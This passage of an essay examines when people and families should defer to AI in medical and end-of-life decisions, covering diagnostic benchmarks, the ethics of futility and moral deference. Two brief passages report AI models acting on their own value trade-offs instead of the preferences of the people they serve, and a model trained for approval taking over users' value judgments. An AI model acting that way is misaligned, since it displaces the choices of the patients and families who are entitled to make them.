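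MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases. Physicians did so in 36 percent with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. A version designed to save money got 81 percent of the complex cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

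The differences are large, but the physicians worked alone, and in practice a generalist would send many of the complex cases to specialists. The researchers did not measure whether anyone received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

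AI has also outperformed physicians on real cases, by a smaller margin. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model on past cases from Beth Israel's emergency department. The team graded the model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent.

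A model can get the final diagnosis right and still reason poorly about the alternatives. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Newer models may do better, but the weakness matters for the daughter because a forecast has to account for everything that might be wrong with her mother.

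The daughter also needs a prognosis, and none of these scores measures how well a system predicts recovery. Unlike a diagnosis, a forecast of a 20 percent chance of going home can't be checked against one patient. Researchers have to look at many patients who received that forecast and see whether about one in five went home.

### When accuracy justifies deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to accept an AI's answer over a human expert's judgment. One view, preemptionism, is that a reliable authority's answer should replace your own reasons. The argument for it is that if the authority has a better track record than you do, mixing your own opinion with its answer will usually make the result worse.

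A doctor who is less accurate overall than an AI can still improve the results by recognizing the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI gets 83 of 100 diagnoses right and the doctor overrules it in 20 of them. If the AI was right in 14 of those 20 cases and the doctor in 5, the total falls from 83 to 74. But if the doctor overrules the AI only after learning something the AI was not given, such as the patient's recent trip to the tropics, the doctor might be right in 14 of the 20 cases and the AI in 5. The total would then rise to 92.

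Lange rejects preemptionism for AI, partly for this reason. An AI's good record may lead people to assume that it has already considered what they know. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who sets aside medical reasoning for its verdict has nothing left to check the verdict with. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that people add to their own. They should withhold deference in any of four situations:

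- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer. This view is therefore closer to preemptionism than its name suggests, because in ordinary cases the doctor's own reasons don't change the outcome. That seems right, since if the AI has already taken a high fever into account, a doctor who adjusts its answer because of the fever counts the same evidence twice.

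Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. MAI-DxO's results strengthen the case for deferring to it on diagnosis, at least if it does as well with real patients. They don't yet justify deferring to it on the mother's chance of going home, because the researchers tested a different task.

### What the directive means

The first legal question is what "reasonable" means. It could refer to what most doctors would do, what most patients would want, or what this woman would have accepted. "Continue treatment" is also unclear. If her kidneys fail next week, dialysis might count as continuing her treatment or as starting a new treatment. The rest of the directive, or anything she said when she signed it, may help clarify these terms.

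State law supplies part of the answer. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law that several states adopted, the daughter must follow her mother's instructions and other known wishes. If these give no answer, she must decide in her mother's best interest, taking her mother's personal values into account. In a state with that law, what most patients would want is at most a fallback. The act also lets a doctor refuse to provide "medically ineffective" care, which the official comment explains as treatment with no significant benefit to the patient.

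An AI can find these rules and explain how they apply, perhaps better than a tired relative or a doctor without legal training. Its reading should have persuasive weight, as an agency's reading of a law does in court. The daughter can ask the hospital's lawyer to check it, and if she and the doctors still disagree, a judge can decide.

The words "significant benefit" also raise a value question, because someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. Doctors have often answered it by calling a treatment "futile".

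### The problem with "futile"

In *The Problem with Futility* (1992), Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued that doctors who call a treatment futile often appear to report a medical fact when they are judging that its goal is not worth pursuing. A ventilator may keep a patient alive but be unable to restore consciousness, so whether it is futile depends on which of these the patient wants.

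The case of Helga Wanglie, an elderly woman in Minneapolis, fits their argument. She was permanently unconscious and on a ventilator. Her doctors thought the ventilator no longer benefited her, but her husband wanted it to continue and believed she would have wanted the same. They did not seriously disagree about the prognosis. The hospital asked a court to appoint someone else to decide for her, but in 1991 the court left the decision with her husband. It ruled only on who should choose, and the doctors' medical knowledge did not entitle them to make that choice.

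In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen tried to define futility with numbers, proposing that doctors could call a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. That gives the word some technical content, but a treatment with a true success rate of 3 percent would still fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Truog and his colleagues also objected that some patients would want to take even a very small chance. Someone who hopes to live until a grandchild is born may reasonably accept odds that most people would refuse.

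An AI should call a treatment "futile" only when it can't achieve anything the patient might want, as with antibiotics for a viral infection. In the example, saying "further treatment is futile" would hide both the patient's 20 percent chance of going home and someone's judgment that that chance is too small.

### Whose values does the model use?

A model that gives the daughter a plain yes or no has to use some set of values, and it may take them from whoever wrote its instructions. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Kun-Hsing Yu, Elizabeth Healey and colleagues described asking GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short boy. Given the same medical facts, it supported the treatment when told to act as the boy's doctor and advised against paying for it when told to act for the insurance company.

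This doesn't show that the model was unreliable, because a person who took those two jobs might also argue differently in each. But a family usually can't see the instructions a hospital or insurer has given a model.

Telling a model which values to use doesn't always solve the problem. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the article, later tested three leading models on triage, the choice of which patients to treat first. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models for Categorical Decisions* (2024), he measured how closely their choices matched a set of preferences before and after he tried to align the models with it. Some models that matched well at first did worse afterward, and small changes in the preferences could change which model ranked best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models acted on their own value trade-offs instead of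 reflecting people's preferences.

People may also adopt a model's values without noticing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model first screened out conversations where the problem was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

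One scale measured "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that a person who leaves moral judgments to the AI will end up with its values instead of their own. The potential is "mild" when someone occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values but still decides for themselves, and "severe" when they systematically leave moral judgment to it. Anthropic, where the lead researchers work, reports rates of about 1 in 70 conversations for mild potential, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe.

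Those rates refer to all conversations, about 40 percent of which involved software development. About 5 percent of conversations on health and wellness had moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

Sharma and colleagues measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. They compare this risk to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use that control to override the patient's values, though many doctors don't. In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a person's values had been distorted. Their method could detect one only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation, so the true number may be higher.

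The ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has four levels, and by this measure a rating of "mild" agrees with a rating of "moderate".

Users usually asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?". More worryingly, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. A company that trains its model to earn approval could therefore teach it to make people's value judgments for them. The daughter may well prefer a model that tells her what to do.

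### Could a better moral reasoner deserve deference?

If the AI is good enough at moral reasoning, perhaps she should do what it tells her. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, knows the facts and has plenty of time to think is more likely than other people to reach a sound conclusion. An AI might eventually meet that description better than any philosopher.

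Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This shows that people found the advice convincing, not that it was right. Researchers can check MAI-DxO's answers against established diagnoses, but they can't score moral advice without making moral judgments of their own. They can test whether the advice is consistent and factually accurate, and a model that fails is a poor adviser, but passing wouldn't give it the kind of track record that the argument for deference requires.

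Alison Hills gives another reason for caution in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that acting well involves understanding why an action is right, and that accepting someone's word doesn't provide that understanding. A daughter who stops treatment only because the AI said so may do the right thing but be unable to explain it to her brother, or later to herself. This is an argument for asking the AI for its reasons and assessing them.

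David Enoch replies to such worries in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that if a friend has better moral judgment than you and your decision could wrong other people, insisting on your own judgment exposes them to extra risk. His argument seems strong when a decision mostly affects others, such as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Even then, the people who are accountable for the hospital's rules should decide whether to adopt the AI's advice.

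Enoch's argument applies less well to the mother's treatment. No moral principle determines how bad she would find life in nursing care, because that depends on her. An AI with perfect moral judgment might tell the daughter that she has a duty to respect her mother's wishes, but it would still have to find out what those wishes are.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to settle part of this dispute. He argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it will act on the reasons that apply to them better than they would by themselves. The argument from track records relies on this idea. But Raz added the condition that deciding correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself. A person's choice about how to die seems clearly to fail this condition.

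People may still choose to hand over such a decision, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't harmful in itself. Some patients ask their families to follow a priest's advice, and a patient could similarly write "do what the AI recommends" in a directive. If the mother had written that with a good idea of how the AI would decide, following its recommendation would carry out her own choice, but she wrote "reasonable" and named her daughter.

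### What the AI should tell the daughter

Applied to this request, the three components give the AI different amounts of authority.

| Question | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| How likely is she to go home? | Settle it for practical purposes, once its forecasts have proved reliable for similar patients |
| Does "treatment" include dialysis? | Offer a reading, with the wording and the law that support it |
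| What would she have chosen? | Offer evidence from her directive and anything else she wrote or said |
| Is a 20 percent chance worth three weeks of this? | Return the question to the daughter, and explain what depends on the answer |

What the mother would have chosen is partly a technical question, because it has a true answer, or at least better and worse guesses. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies in which relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices, and found that they were right 68 percent of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's writings to predict what that patient would want.

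If such a model proved more accurate than relatives, the daughter would have good reason to listen to it. The law would still give her the decision. Her mother may have chosen her because she wanted someone who loved her to decide, not because she expected her daughter to guess best.

The AI could therefore tell the daughter that her mother's chance of going home is about 20 percent. It could add that treatment is still reasonable if her mother would accept life in nursing care, but probably isn't if she would rather die than live that way, unless the chance of going home is above 25 percent. That threshold comes from the second patient in the first table, with the chance of nursing care held at 30 percent. The AI could then quote the part of the directive that seems most relevant and ask the daughter which description is closer to her mother.

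### Values inside the forecast

Someone could object that this answer separates components that can't be separated. Values affect a forecast through inductive risk, because the people who build the system have to decide which errors are worse. In intensive care, values can also enter the forecast through the medical records.

The forecast of a 20 percent chance of going home may partly reflect earlier doctors' decisions to stop treatment, as well as the course of pneumonia itself. Suppose it comes from 100 earlier patients, of whom 20 went home, 30 went into nursing care and 50 died. Suppose also that doctors stopped treating 40 of them early because the outlook seemed poor, and that all 40 died. Of the 60 whose treatment continued, a third went home and half went into nursing care. With continued treatment, the right figure for the whole group is 20 percent if the other 40 would have died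 anyway, and about 33 percent if they were no sicker than the rest.

This can reverse a recommendation. For the patient who dreads intensive care, the value of continuing treatment was −7, so the AI would have told her family to stop, partly because other families had stopped. With the figures for the 60 patients whose treatment continued, the value is about 33 + 5 − 30 = 8, and she should continue.

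A forecast may contain value judgments, as the objection says, but this example shows how to find one. Someone who knows how hospitals produce their records can recalculate the forecast without the early deaths and report both numbers. The true figure doesn't depend on whether the daughter hopes for 20 or 33 percent, and better data could narrow the range, for example from hospitals that rarely stop treatment early. But she couldn't learn from such data how much her mother would have minded nursing care.

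In some words, fact and value are harder to separate. Sharma and colleagues note that a claim about someone's height is a matter of fact, while a claim about their moral character is a matter of value. "Suffering" and "recovery" fall in between. The AI can partly avoid the problem by describing what will happen. If it says "She will probably recognize you but won't be able to feed herself," the daughter can decide whether to call that a recovery.

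### The cost of asking

The other objection is that an AI that returns every value choice would be useless. Intensive care involves hundreds of small decisions, such as how often to take blood, and each trades some discomfort for information. No relative could make all these decisions, and a good doctor wouldn't ask them to.

But the AI needs to ask only when the answer could change the decision. For the patient who would accept nursing care, continuing treatment is better under either forecast. It would remain slightly better even if she had no chance of going home and a 30 percent chance of surviving in nursing care, since 12 − 10 is above zero. The AI can therefore recommend treatment without asking her family how much she would mind another week on the ventilator, unless the burden might be far greater than 10. For the patient who would rather die than live in nursing care, whether to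 continue depends on *v*, so the AI should ask about that. Hospitals can cover most small decisions with general rules that patients can object to.

If the mother's heart stops and her directive doesn't mention resuscitation, the staff have no time to discuss her values. They would normally try to revive her, because the daughter can stop treatment later but can't reverse a death. That default is itself a value choice, and it causes suffering for patients who would have refused. The hospital should therefore choose its default openly and in advance, and the AI should ask about resuscitation while there is still time.

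Families also differ in how much help they want. In a study published in 2009, Douglas White and colleagues asked 169 people who were making decisions for patients in intensive care whether doctors should give a recommendation on limiting life support. Of these, 56 percent preferred to hear a recommendation and 42 percent preferred not to. An AI that always or never gave one would fail one of these groups, but it can ask the daughter which she prefers. If she wants a recommendation, the AI should state what it has assumed about her mother so that she can correct it.
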